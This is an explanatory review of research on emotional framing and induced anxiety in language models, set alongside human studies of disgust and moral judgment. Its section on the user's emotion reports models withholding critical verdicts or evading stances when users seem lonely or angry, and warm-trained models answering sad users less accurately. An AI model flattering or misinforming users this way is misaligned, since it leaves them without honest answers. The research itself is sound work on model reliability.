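# How emotional framing and induced anxiety change the judgments of language models

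## What is manipulated, what is measured, and whose emotion it is

Emotional framing adds emotional content to a question or case without changing its stated core facts. An emotion induction is a procedure meant to put someone into an emotional state before a task, and psychologists have used sad films, foul smells and written memories to do this. Since 2023, researchers have tried both on large language models. They add a traumatic story, a lonely user or a remorseful wrongdoer to the prompt and measure how the model's answers change.

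Much of this work borrows its designs from psychology, where experimenters have long studied whether a passing mood changes what people condemn. It also matters in practice, because many real questions to chatbots come with emotional text, such as an account of a quarrel or loss from someone seeking advice. Yet Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, note that most tests of moral reasoning in models leave emotion out. When applied to a model, words such as "anxiety" or "mood" refer to a pattern in its answers. Researchers can run these experiments without settling whether the model feels anything.

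### How earlier text changes a later answer

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the text so far. The program picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the computation again. The text so far includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation, anything an experimenter has placed before the question (a preprompt), and the part of the answer already written. A paragraph about a car crash therefore enters the computation even when the question after it is unrelated. After training, the model may give such a paragraph very little weight, and only an experiment can show how much it affects the answer.

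Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely token. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3, A comes out seven times in ten at temperature 1 and more than 98 times in a hundred at 0.2. Saim and Jiang used 0.2 to get stable ratings. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, used 1.0 to get natural variation between runs, and they ran every configuration 18 times. A low temperature can hide an effect. If a passage cut the probability of A from 0.95 to 0.7, answers sampled at 0.2 would hardly change.

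### Incidental and integral emotion

An integral emotion arises from the matter being judged, while an incidental emotion arises from something unrelated. In an example from *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016), a charity worker approaches someone eating ice cream in a park on a sunny day and shows them a photograph of a starving seven-year-old. Pity for the child is integral to the decision whether to give. The good mood from the sunshine is incidental, although it may also affect the size of the donation.

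The best-known explanation of why sunshine would affect a donation is the theory of affect-as-information, which Schwarz (2010) sets out in full in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*. People facing a judgment in effect ask themselves "How do I feel about this?" and use the feeling as evidence. That works well when the feeling comes from the thing they are judging. But people notice their feelings more readily than the sources of those feelings, and they tend to assume that a feeling is about whatever they are attending to. So they can mistake a mood caused by the weather for a reaction to a person, a proposal or a life.

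The theory began with two experiments by Schwarz and Clore (1983), reported in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In one, 84 people answered questions about their lives, and they reported more satisfaction on sunny days than on rainy ones. The effect of rain disappeared when the interviewer, pretending to call from out of town, first asked about the weather. Once people had a reason to attribute their low mood to the rain, they stopped using it to judge their lives. In the other experiment, 61 students described a happy or a sad event, and some were told that the small, odd room they were in might depress people. This explanation also removed the effect of sadness. Giving people an outside cause for their mood did not change the effect of good moods in either experiment, which the theory had not predicted.

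Schwarz points out that integral feelings come with the facts that cause them. If a photograph of a starving child raises donations, the cause may be pity or simply the knowledge that a child is starving. Experimenters use incidental feelings to separate the effect of the feeling from the effect of the facts. This is harder with a model, because a prompt conveys emotion in words, and words nearly always convey facts too.

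### The judge, the user and the character

Experiments on models differ in whose emotion they manipulate, so their results mean different things. The emotion may belong to the judge who gives the verdict, the user who asks for it, or a character in the case. In one of Saim and Jiang's cases, somebody buys a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting a dog from a shelter, and the judge has to say how acceptable that is. This case can be run with the emotion assigned to any of the three.

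To influence the model as judge, experimenters put an unrelated emotional passage before the case. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used short narratives, including one about a foul smell, and in one of their three tests they joined the narrative to the dilemma with the word "Later". Ho and colleagues instead had the model write a scene that would evoke the target emotion without naming it, then kept the scene in the conversation as the model's own statement before a gambling game. The study that gave models accounts of trauma before an anxiety questionnaire also used this approach. All of these studies copy the classic human experiment, in which an experimenter disgusts volunteers with a smell or a film clip and then asks them about an unrelated act.

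In the user version, the puppy story stays the same, but the system prompt has an added line saying that the user has been lonely lately. The closest human parallel is someone in tears asking a friend for an honest opinion. The friend may soften the answer out of tact without changing their mind.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, measured this softening in seven models, all released in 2025 or earlier. They took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model first commented on the post as a story about an unnamed narrator, under five differently worded instructions, and its majority verdict counted as its independent view. It then received the same post as a message from the user. Even without a line about the user's mood, this change made the models withhold between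 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of their critical verdicts. Adding such a line raised this share further, on average by 12.9 percentage points for loneliness, 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy.

When Li and colleagues ran a parallel test on unpopular opinions, the models seldom switched to agreement. More often, they stopped taking a position. When the user was angry, GPT-4o's shifts from disagreement to no stance rose by 63.2 points. This looks far more like tact or evasion than a changed moral view. A model that still condemns the act when a stranger did it can make the critical judgment but leaves it out of its response.

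A user's sadness can also affect answers to questions that don't obviously call for tact. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to write more warmly and compared their errors on factual and medical questions with those of the original models. The warm versions had error rates 6.8 percentage points higher on plain questions and 11.9 points higher when the user's message also expressed sadness. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The change with sadness is a fault, because the correct answers to these questions don't depend on how the user feels.

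The character version changes the case being judged. Saim and Jiang pair "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy" with a variant that begins "Feeling joy". Remorse implies that the buyer sees something wrong in the purchase, and many people hold that an agent's attitude affects how the act should be judged. A model that rates the two sentences differently may therefore be responding to a relevant difference. Saim and Jiang describe the emotion as not directly tied to the act and appeal to affect-as-information, but that theory concerns the feelings of the person judging, and the remorse here is the buyer's. With human participants, this would count as changing the story, not inducing a mood.

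So only the judge version resembles the classic human experiments, and even there the resemblance can fail, because the model may connect a passage aimed at the judge with somebody else. Shaw and colleagues gave one small model, Qwen3-4B, a passage about an untidy roommate followed by an unrelated dilemma. In its written reasoning before the answer, the model suggested that "maybe the user is in a bad mood", then considered what such a person would be likely to do. A model may also be complying with a request to act afraid. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) prompted models to take on an emotion before choosing between a sure sum and a gamble. In the paper's sample trace, the model works out that the gamble has the better expected value, then declines it "since the user wants me to show fear". (The paper also used activation steering, which changes the model's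 internal activations directly and so avoids putting the request into words.) In first-person cases, whoever writes "I am buying a puppy" is the character, but a model may well take them for the user too.

### What the experiments count

The simplest measure is an acceptability rating from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The result, called the shift, is the rating with emotion minus the rating without it.

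Forced choices offer two actions, labelled A and B. Researchers can count the answers, but where the program exposes its token probabilities they can do better. Shaw and colleagues took cases in which one action follows a moral rule and the other breaks it, and computed

p(follows) / (p(follows) + p(breaks)).

If the rule-following action has a probability of 0.6 and the rule-breaking one 0.3, the measure is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 0.67. They averaged over both orders of the options because models can favour an answer for its position. A strength of this kind of measure is that it can detect shifts too small to change the printed answer, but this also means that a reported shift may not have changed any decisions.

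Anxiety questionnaires come from clinical psychology. The state part of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI-s) has 20 items about how one feels right now and is scored from 20 to 80. The State-Trait Inventory for Cognitive and Somatic Anxiety (STICSA) has 21 items, each rated on a four-point scale. A model that scores high just after a frightening text is in an "anxiety-like state" in the sense that its answers would count as anxious if a person gave them. A high score could reflect a general change in the model or just a reply that matches the tone of the preceding text, and telling these apart requires testing the model on another task.

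One such task tests for social bias. The model reads about, say, an old man and a young woman at a bank, and is asked who could not work the app. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell, and naming either person counts as biased. Finally, in legal verdict tasks, the model decides on guilt or a penalty. The emotional material in these tasks usually concerns the defendant or the victim, so most of these studies are character versions.

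To compare results across such different scales, psychologists use the effect size d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores around their mean). If volunteers in a neutral state rate the puppy purchase at 4.6 on average, disgusted volunteers rate it at 4.2, and the standard deviation in both groups is 1.6, then d = 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that these labels are arbitrary and that a treatment that reliably lowered suicide rates would matter a great deal even with a d of 0.1.

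The denominator of d, the standard deviation, makes it hard to compare models with people. Among volunteers, it reflects how much people differ. One model answering the same question fifty times at a low temperature may have a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the same drop of 0.4 points gives a d of 2, even though the judgment has moved no further. Lakens shows that the study design can change an effect size even within human research. He takes two sets of scores with means one point apart and computes the share of variance explained, another common effect size. It is 0.26 if the scores belong to different people and 0.71 if the same people gave both. The raw shift in scale points is usually safer for comparing models with people, provided that both used the same scale.

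### Why neutral text has to be tested too

Adding an emotional passage to a prompt also makes the prompt longer, changes its topic and style, and puts a story in front of a question that used to stand alone. Any of these changes might affect the answer. A matched neutral control is an unemotional passage of the same length and form. The effect of the emotion is the difference between the model's answers after the emotional passage and its answers after the control.

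The choice of baseline can make a large difference to the measured effect. Shaw and colleagues tested every dilemma with pleasant, neutral and unpleasant passages, and with no passage. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages lowered the rule-following measure of Llama-3.2-3B by more than 30 points on average compared with no passage. But pleasant and neutral passages also lowered this model's measure. Compared with neutral passages, the largest average drop in any of the models was a little over 10 points. Without the neutral condition, the entire 30-point drop would have been attributed to negative emotion.

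Many experiments lack this comparison. Saim and Jiang's baseline drops "Feeling remorse" from the sentence about the puppy instead of replacing it with a phrase such as "Feeling awake". Li and colleagues compare a described user with an undescribed one. Even a joyful user gained 7.8 points of leniency, so a good part of the 12.9 points for a lonely user may come from the presence of any personal remark. A comparison with a user who mentions having recently moved house would help to settle this. Ibrahim and colleagues included something close to a control, because some of their added sentences concerned only how much depended on the answer. Those sentences did not change the 7.4-point gap between warm and original models, while emotional ones widened it to 8.9 points.

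## Human experiments on disgust, mood and moral judgment

Most of the human experiments on passing feelings and moral judgment use disgust. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) explain that anger is less suitable because it usually comes with the thought that somebody has behaved badly. Rotting food can disgust people when nobody has done anything wrong, so disgust gives a cleaner test of whether a feeling can change a moral judgment on its own.

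The test mattered because psychologists disagreed about where moral judgments come from. Jonathan Haidt proposed in 2001 that quick feelings cause most moral judgments and that people find reasons for them afterwards. His opponents think reasoning plays the larger part, for instance reasoning about who gets hurt. If a bad smell could make bribery seem worse, that would strongly support Haidt's view.

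### The founding experiments

Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotised 64 highly suggestible volunteers to feel "a brief pang of disgust" on reading a particular word, and to forget the instruction. The word was "take" for half of the groups and "often" for the other half. The volunteers then read six short stories about wrongdoing, three with each word. In one story, a congressman who campaigns against corruption either "will take bribes" or "is often bribed". The volunteers rated how wrong each act was by marking a line, and the researchers converted the marks to scores from 0 to 100. Each word disgusted half of the volunteers but not the others, so the same sentences served as both the emotional text and its neutral control, a closer match than in most later disgust experiments.

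Wheatley and Haidt analysed the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction. Their average rating was 73.9 for stories with their disgust word and 64.7 for stories without it. In a second experiment, with 63 such people, the gap shrank to 3.8 points (73.4 against 69.6) and was statistically significant on only one of two tests. This time Wheatley and Haidt also asked about something in each story other than the offence, such as shopping malls after a story about shoplifting. The disgust word did not significantly change those answers, so it had not made people more negative about everything.

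One story in the second experiment contained no offence. Dan, who schedules discussions for his student council, picks topics that appeal to both professors and students. Participants rated the wrongness of this at 2.7 on average when the story left out their disgust word and 14.0 when it included the word. One participant explained, "It just seems like he's up to something."

Three years later, Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues induced disgust without hypnosis in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008). They used a foul smell from a novelty "fart spray", a filthy desk, a written memory of something disgusting and a film scene in which a drug addict digs through a revolting toilet. On a seven-point scale where lower numbers mean stronger condemnation, people averaged 3.75 without the spray, 3.15 with a little of it and 3.18 with a lot. The other three methods made judgments harsher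 only among people who scored high on a questionnaire about attention to their own bodies, such as noticing hunger or a dry throat. In a pilot study, people put their arms into a slimy substance, but their moral judgments did not change, and Schnall's group suggested that the source of the disgust had been too obvious.

Also in 2008, Schnall, Benton and Harvey showed the toilet scene to 43 people and had about half of them wash their hands afterwards. Those who washed judged six acts less harshly. Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) gave 57 people Swedish Bitters (a herbal digestive aid), sweet fruit punch or water, and asked them to judge the six stories from Wheatley and Haidt's first experiment. The people who drank the bitters judged much more harshly. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, give the original differences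 as d = 1.09 against water and 1.22 against punch. Among the 19 political conservatives, d was 2.21.

Pleasant feelings also seemed to affect moral judgment. In *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment*, Valdesolo and DeSteno (2006) showed people either a comedy clip or a documentary. They then asked about the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. People who had watched the comedy were more likely to approve of pushing him.

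Landy and Goodwin later converted the disgust results to a common scale, on which a positive d means disgust made judgments harsher. Their figures cover everyone analysed in each experiment, including people who pay little attention to their bodies.

| Experiment | Source of disgust | People | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheatley and Haidt, first | Hypnosis | 45 | 0.53 |
| Wheatley and Haidt, second | Hypnosis | 63 | 0.25 |
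| Schnall, Haidt and colleagues | Foul smell | 120 | 0.75 |
| Schnall, Haidt and colleagues | Filthy desk | 43 | 0.13 |
| Schnall, Haidt and colleagues | Written memory | 69 | 0.04 |
| Schnall, Haidt and colleagues | Film scene | 133 | 0.27 |
| Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, pilot | Slimy substance | 43 | −0.12 |
| Schnall, Benton and Harvey | Film scene, with or without hand-washing | 43 | 0.85 |
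| Eskine and colleagues | Bitter drink | 54 | 1.16 |

### A failed replication and the missing studies

Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014), in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, repeated the hand-washing experiment with 126 people, enough for a 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The film disgusted them, but washing made no difference to their judgments (d = 0.01). Schnall objected that so many volunteers had chosen extreme ratings that the scale left little room for a difference (a ceiling effect). Yarkoni (2014) rejected this in *There is no ceiling effect in Johnson, Cheung, & Donnellan (2014)*. Because everyone saw the film, the experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that disgust makes people harsher and washing fails to remove it.

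Landy and Goodwin ran a much broader test, a meta-analysis of 50 experiments on incidental disgust that they found by searching databases and asking researchers for unpublished results. They averaged the effects, giving more weight to the more precise studies, and got d = 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19. By their calculation, an effect of this size explains 0.3% of the variation in people's moral judgments, and a simple two-group experiment would need 2,598 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with the 133 people in the largest founding experiment.

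The average effect was 0.17 in the 31 published experiments and 0.03 in the 19 unpublished ones. Publication bias could produce such a gap. Suppose that disgust has no effect, and that many laboratories each compare 20 disgusted people with 20 others. By chance, most of their results will fall between −0.6 and 0.6, and a positive result is statistically significant only if it is at least about 0.64. If journals publish only significant positive results, readers will see large effects where none exists.

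A graph called a funnel plot can reveal this. It shows each study's effect against its precision. Large studies cluster near the average at the top, and small ones spread out on both sides further down. Among the published disgust experiments, too many of the small studies lay on the side of large positive effects. Landy and Goodwin corrected for this with a method called trim and fill, which has three steps:

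1. Remove the most extreme small studies from the crowded side until the rest look symmetrical, and take the average of the rest as the centre.
2. Put the removed studies back, and add an invented mirror image of each one on the other side of that centre.
3. Average the whole set again.

Landy and Goodwin applied the method to the published studies, whose average had been 0.17. It added ten studies, and the average fell to −0.01, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.10. People often describe this incorrectly as a fall from 0.11.

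The ten added studies are a guess, since a funnel plot can also be lopsided because small experiments used stronger methods. That is plausible here, as some laboratories served bitter drinks and others showed pictures. The unpublished experiments are better evidence because their average of 0.03 is close to zero and doesn't depend on invented data. However, the corrected interval includes effects of up to 0.10, so these results cannot distinguish a very small effect from none.

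Landy and Goodwin call 0.11 a plausible upper bound for a separate reason. Many of the experimental methods may cause moral disapproval as well as disgust. Viewers of the toilet scene may disapprove of the addict. Volunteers who are seated at a greasy desk or shown nauseating pictures without warning may resent the experimenter. If this disapproval leads people to judge other acts more harshly, it may account for part of the 0.11, and disgust itself probably contributes less. The bound rests on this argument about confounding, not on the statistical interval around the estimate, which extends to 0.19. Pictures of rotting animals avoid part of the problem, because nobody in them is behaving badly. In two experiments by Case, Oaten and Stevenson, people who saw disgusting pictures judged no differently from people who saw neutral or merely unpleasant ones.

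### The reply, and the experiments that tested it

The original researchers, Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, replied the same year in *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings*, arguing that the meta-analysis had drawn the wrong conclusions from its results. According to Ghelfi and colleagues, Schnall's group defended taste and smell as especially potent ways to induce disgust, and argued that disgust mainly affects people who do not connect it with its real source. The second claim follows from affect-as-information, since people discount a feeling once they know where it came from. In the 2008 experiments, the effect also depended on people's attention to their own bodies. Landy and Goodwin stood by their reading in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate* (2015).

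The meta-analysis partly supports the claim about taste and smell. The average effect was 0.37 for these methods, compared with 0.13 for visual ones and 0.04 for imagined or remembered disgust. But the high average depends heavily on two experiments. Of the six taste or smell experiments on moral violations in Landy and Goodwin's table, the one with the bitter drink had an effect of 1.16 and one with fart spray 0.75. The other four, including another with fart spray, had effects between −0.18 and 0.11. The bitter drink result also counts against the idea that people must not notice the source of their disgust, because they can hardly miss a horrible taste.

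It is also unclear how to interpret experiments in which disgust doesn't change moral judgments. Schnall's group said the slimy substance had no effect because it was too obviously disgusting. Landy and Goodwin object that the same could be said of almost any experiment that disgusts people without changing their judgments. Unless researchers state in advance how much disgust is too much, no result could count against the theory.

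Johnson, Wortman and colleagues (2016) later tested whether the effect of disgust on moral judgment depends on how much people attend to their bodily states or how readily they notice their own mood. In *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, they report that disgust did not directly make judgments harsher in two samples totalling 1,412 people, and that neither trait changed this.

Ghelfi and colleagues tested the bitter drink in 11 combined replications, run at eight universities in the United States and Europe with 1,137 people in total. People still found the bitters disgusting, rating them 5.84 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.36 for water and 1.95 for the sweet drink. On the 100-point scale of moral wrongness, the bitter group averaged 70.65 and the water group 68.94. This difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the confidence interval included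 zero. The sweet group averaged 71.29, slightly harsher than the bitter group.

That last number weakens the claim about disgust more than the small size of the difference does. If the laboratories had compared the bitter drink only with water, they might have reported weak support for an effect of disgust. One of their analyses, which took political orientation into account, did find a significant difference between the two. The researchers then separately analysed the 543 people who had no idea what the experiment was about, who should show the effect if awareness removes it. Among them, the bitter group averaged 72.42 and the water group 67.90, a significant difference. But the sweet group averaged 72.15, so any flavoured drink seems to have had about as much effect as the disgusting one.

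The replications included only 142 conservatives in the main comparison for that group, too few to rule out a modest political difference. Ratings of the six stories also agreed poorly with one another, so their average is a noisy measure. But the researchers found no story that the bitter group judged more harshly than both other groups did.

Researchers still disagree about incidental disgust. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* (2024) describes it as unclear whether the effects replicate, are specific to disgust or exist at all. Mancini (2025) calls the wider debate about disgust and morality unresolved. Small experiments continue. In the first study in *Scents of right and wrong* (2026), 36 students in Guangzhou each took part in three sessions, one with a smell of strawberry, one with a smell of fish and one with plain water. Including pleasant and neutral conditions is better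 than comparing a stench with nothing. The researchers justified the sample size by citing similar experiments that had found medium-sized effects. If publication bias inflated those effects, a sample based on them will be too small. With 36 people, an experiment of this kind can reliably detect only effects of roughly half a standard deviation or more, which is several times Landy and Goodwin's estimate.

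### Other unpleasant feelings

Even a reliable effect might have little to do with disgust itself. Wheatley and Haidt acknowledged this, since they had not tested whether sadness, anger or a headache would do the same. The film experiment by Schnall's group did include sadness, which had a different effect from disgust, but sadness is usually less arousing, and that could explain the difference. Cheng, Ottati and Price (2013) found that several other arousing emotions also made moral judgments harsher, which suggests that arousal may matter more than disgust.

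Physical discomfort can affect moral judgment more than disgust does. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences while holding one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. Those with a hand in ice water judged most severely, particularly when the offence was moderate.

In their second study, people with a hand in the imitation vomit recommended harsher punishment for purity violations, such as sexual or bodily taboos, than for other offences, and ice water had the opposite effect. Several earlier experiments had similar results. If people treat disgust as evidence that an act is wrong, it should influence them most when the act itself is a little disgusting. But when Landy and Goodwin pooled the research, the average effect was about the same for purity violations (0.10) as for everything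 else (0.11).

### People who are easily disgusted

All of these experiments concern temporary disgust. Other studies measure disgust sensitivity, a lasting trait, by asking people how strongly they react to things such as mould or vomit. People who score high also tend to condemn more. In the meta-analysis *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.23 across 512 effects. This is much stronger than the experimental result, which Landy and Goodwin convert to a correlation of 0.06.

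A correlation between traits does not show that feeling disgusted changes a judgment, because participants in such a study need not feel disgust while answering. The same correlation could arise even if disgust never altered moral judgments. It is therefore not enough to conclude that the experiments were too weak to detect an effect that is clear in everyday life.

Landy and Goodwin describe two ways this could happen. Strict people may become more sensitive to disgust because they notice more rule-breaking, and much of what disgusts us in daily life, such as dog mess on a pavement, is there because somebody broke a rule. A third factor, such as political conservatism, could also produce both traits. Conservatives tend to score higher on disgust sensitivity, and under some conditions they are also more punitive.

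Four studies by Landy and Piazza give another reason for caution. Sensitivity to many other feelings also predicted moral judgments, and disgust sensitivity predicted judgments with no moral content, including ratings of competence and beauty. Some people may react strongly to most things, which would show in their answers to questionnaires about both disgust and wrongdoing.

The difference between trait and state also matters for newer claims about when disgust has an effect. *So gross and yet so far away* argues that disgust influences judgments of distant wrongs, such as a politician's corruption, more than judgments of wrongs close to home. But at least two of its studies measured disgust sensitivity, which is a trait. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* warns against inferring the effects of a temporary emotion from those of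 the matching trait, because there is very little evidence that the two affect moral judgment in the same way.

### Whether disgust ever changes the verdict

The philosopher Joshua May argues in *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?* (2014) that even if the positive experiments all replicated, they would show slightly harsher ratings and no general shift from "permissible" to "wrong". He was replying to several philosophers who had drawn larger conclusions from them. Jesse Prinz used them to argue that a negative emotion is enough to make someone believe that an act is wrong, and Joshua Greene used them to cast doubt on moral intuitions that conflict with doing the most good overall.

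In the smell experiment, the average rating fell from 3.75 to about 3.15 on a scale with its midpoint at 4, so even people who smelled nothing were on the condemning side on average. Most individual stories also showed no significant effect. In the first hypnosis experiment, only the stories about bribery and sex between cousins showed one, and the overall result came from averaging across all six stories.

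Dan's story is the hardest case for May, because Dan did nothing wrong. Some philosophers wrote that the hypnotised volunteers had condemned him. May answers that the average rating of 14 out of 100 is close to "not at all morally wrong". Using some individual ratings given in an earlier draft of Wheatley and Haidt's paper, he calculates that only about a fifth of the people who read the story with their disgust word rated Dan above 15, and two rated him above 65. The remark that Dan was "up to something" may have come from one of the very few people who thought so.

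May compares a shift of this size with the effect of a typeface to show how little it may mean. Laham, Alter and Goodwin (2009) gave people stories in print that was either easy or hard to read. On a ten-point scale of wrongness, an easy-to-read story that followed three hard ones averaged 7.54, while a hard-to-read story that followed three easy ones averaged 8.70. The difference is about as large as those in the disgust experiments.

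May's point about the midpoint applies better to some scales than to others. Wheatley and Haidt's scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" morally wrong, so 50 does not separate permissible from wrong, and somebody who marks 14 may well mean "slightly wrong". May accepts that such scales might have no true midpoint. Landy and Goodwin's meta-analysis also does not rule out an effect on judgments of harmless acts. In 13 experiments that included such acts, disgust raised ratings of wrongness by d = 0.21, although the unpublished experiments showed no significant effect.

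Some people can also switch between judging an act wrong and judging it acceptable while the average rating stays on the same side. This is most likely in cases that divide opinion. Participants in the footbridge experiment answered yes or no, and the comedy clip changed how many approved. When the decision is a matter of degree, such as the length of a prison sentence, a small shift in how severely people judge changes the outcome even if nobody changes their mind about right and wrong.

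## Distressing texts and the anxiety scores models report

Before testing whether an emotion changes people's judgments, experimenters usually check that they have induced it. Ghelfi and colleagues, for example, asked people how disgusting they found the bitter drink. Several groups have given language models anxiety questionnaires for the same purpose. Distressing text reliably raises the models' scores, but researchers disagree about what the scores measure.

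### Giving a questionnaire to a model

In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023, revised 2024), Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues gave the STICSA anxiety questionnaire to twelve models. They sent each of the 21 items, such as "I feel agonized over my problems", in a separate prompt with four numbered answers from "almost never" to "almost always". They capped the output at one token, so the model could return only a number. Each model's score therefore combines 21 separate conversations. The model's earlier answers were not in its input, so it could not simply repeat them.

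Such a score could still be meaningless, because a model can pick an answer for its position in the list, and its training text may include the questionnaire along with typical answers. Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore ran every item with its answers in all 24 possible orders, then did the same with a reworded version of each item. A model passed if its average score varied little between the 24 orders (a variance below 0.4) and if the items it rated high in the original wording also tended to score high in the new one (a correlation above 0.5). A model that always picked the first answer would average 1 in a quarter of the orders, 2 in another quarter and so on, for a variance of 1.25.

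Six of the twelve passed: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Google's PaLM 2 and Falcon-40B-Instruct. GPT-4 did best on both tests, with a variance of 0.035 and a correlation of 0.78. GPT-3 and Falcon only just passed, with variances of 0.36 and 0.39 and correlations of 0.53 and 0.51. Claude 2 failed because its answers to the original and reworded items were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11), though its average hardly changed with the order of the answer options.

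### Passages about feeling anxious

To induce anxiety, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe, in about 100 words, something that made them feel anxious. For the neutral passages, they asked for a fact the model knew, and one answer described how Ruth Wakefield invented the chocolate chip cookie. They collected ten passages of each kind and put one before every STICSA item, along with the request that had produced it. All six models received the same passages, so Claude 1, for instance, was given an OpenAI model's account of its anxiety where Claude's own earlier answer would normally appear.

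All six models scored higher after the anxious passages than after the neutral ones, but only four scored higher than they had with no passage. GPT-3 averaged 3.14 points per item without a passage and 3.09 after an anxious one, and Falcon went from 3.21 to 3.16. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that these two models already scored too high to rise much, though the scale runs to 4. Since both still scored higher after anxious passages than after neutral ones, the neutral passages must have lowered their scores. Whether the anxious passages had a clear effect on these two models therefore depends on the baseline.

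GPT-3 and Falcon were also the only two models trained without human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer. Coda-Forno and colleagues think this method may keep baseline scores low. That is plausible, but the two models differ from the other four in other ways too, and they were the ones that barely passed the checks.

### Trauma narratives and relaxation exercises

The best-known experiment of this kind used longer and more harrowing texts. Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, tested one version of GPT-4 between November 2023 and March 2024. They used the STAI-s, which has items such as "I am tense", and told the model to answer about its "current state". The experiment had four parts:

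1. For the baseline, they gave the model the 20 items one at a time and added up the answers. They did this five times, shuffling the answer options.
2. For the induction, they put a first-person account of a traumatic event, about 300 words long, before each item. There were five accounts, and each went through five runs.
3. For the relaxation, they put a mindfulness exercise of similar length after the account. They tried all 25 pairings of five accounts and five exercises, once each.
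4. As neutral controls, they replaced the trauma account with a text about two-chamber legislatures, and the exercise with text from a vacuum-cleaner manual.

GPT-4 had the full account in its input for every item, whereas a person would read it once and might calm down while filling in the form.

The average score was 30.8 at baseline and 67.8 after the trauma accounts. In people, a score of 20 to 37 counts as no or low anxiety, and 45 or more counts as high. The account of a road accident raised the score least, and the military account raised it most.

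| Trauma account | Mean score after the account | Lowest and highest scores after the five exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Road accident | 61.6 | 34 and 49 |
| Attack by a stranger | 63.6 | 31 and 46 |
| Ambush in an armed conflict | 65.0 | 37 and 53 |
| Natural disaster | 71.4 | 31 and 53 |
| Military experience | 77.2 | 45 and 70 |

After the exercises, the reported average score was 44.4, still well above the baseline. (The 25 individual scores in the paper average 45.3, because the scores for one exercise, about a sunset, do not match its printed average. The difference is too small to matter.) The exercises worked least well after the military account, where scores still averaged 61.6. The most effective exercise, which GPT had written to suit chatbots, lowered the average across the five accounts to 35.6.

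A rise of 37 points is more than nine times the standard deviation of the baseline runs. This is not comparable to a Cohen's d of 9 in people, because at temperature 0 the baseline runs differed mainly in the order of the answer options.

The legislature text led to lower anxiety scores than any trauma account, and the vacuum-cleaner manual lowered the score less than any exercise, so length alone probably doesn't explain the results. But the legislature text differs from a survivor's story in more than emotion. The same driver's first-person account of an uneventful drive would have been a closer match.

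Ben-Zion and colleagues measured only GPT-4's questionnaire answers. They asked it no moral questions and did not test whether it became more socially biased after the traumatic accounts or less biased after the relaxation exercises. Readers could easily assume otherwise, because the paper proposes relaxation texts as a way to reduce bias, and the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, UZH News' *ChatGPT on the Couch?*, states that negative content makes ChatGPT "behave in a more racist or sexist manner" just before it describes the experiment. The evidence for this claim comes from a separate bias test by Coda-Forno and colleagues.

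### Repeating the experiment on newer models

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) repeated the trauma experiment with the original texts on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. In all four models, the anxiety score rose after the trauma accounts and fell after the relaxation exercises. The vacuum-cleaner manual, which had lowered the score somewhat in the original study, did not lower it in this one.

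Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues at TU Dresden found a similar pattern with more emotions. According to the university's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026), they used standardised texts to induce anxiety, fear, anger, disgust, sadness, worry and stress in six models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. The models then rated these states on scales like those psychologists use. Mindfulness texts, such as a breathing exercise, lowered the ratings. The researchers do not believe that the models have real emotions, but they propose testing psychological treatments on models before trials with patients.

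Schulz and Scheuber point out that in the Dresden data, the mindfulness text also lowered the ratings of models in which nobody had induced any emotion, by more than half. The text may therefore simply be making calm answers more likely, rather than countering an induced emotion.

The effects are real, in that other researchers can reproduce them, but short-lived. The text doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set by training), so the score returns to its baseline in any new conversation without the text.

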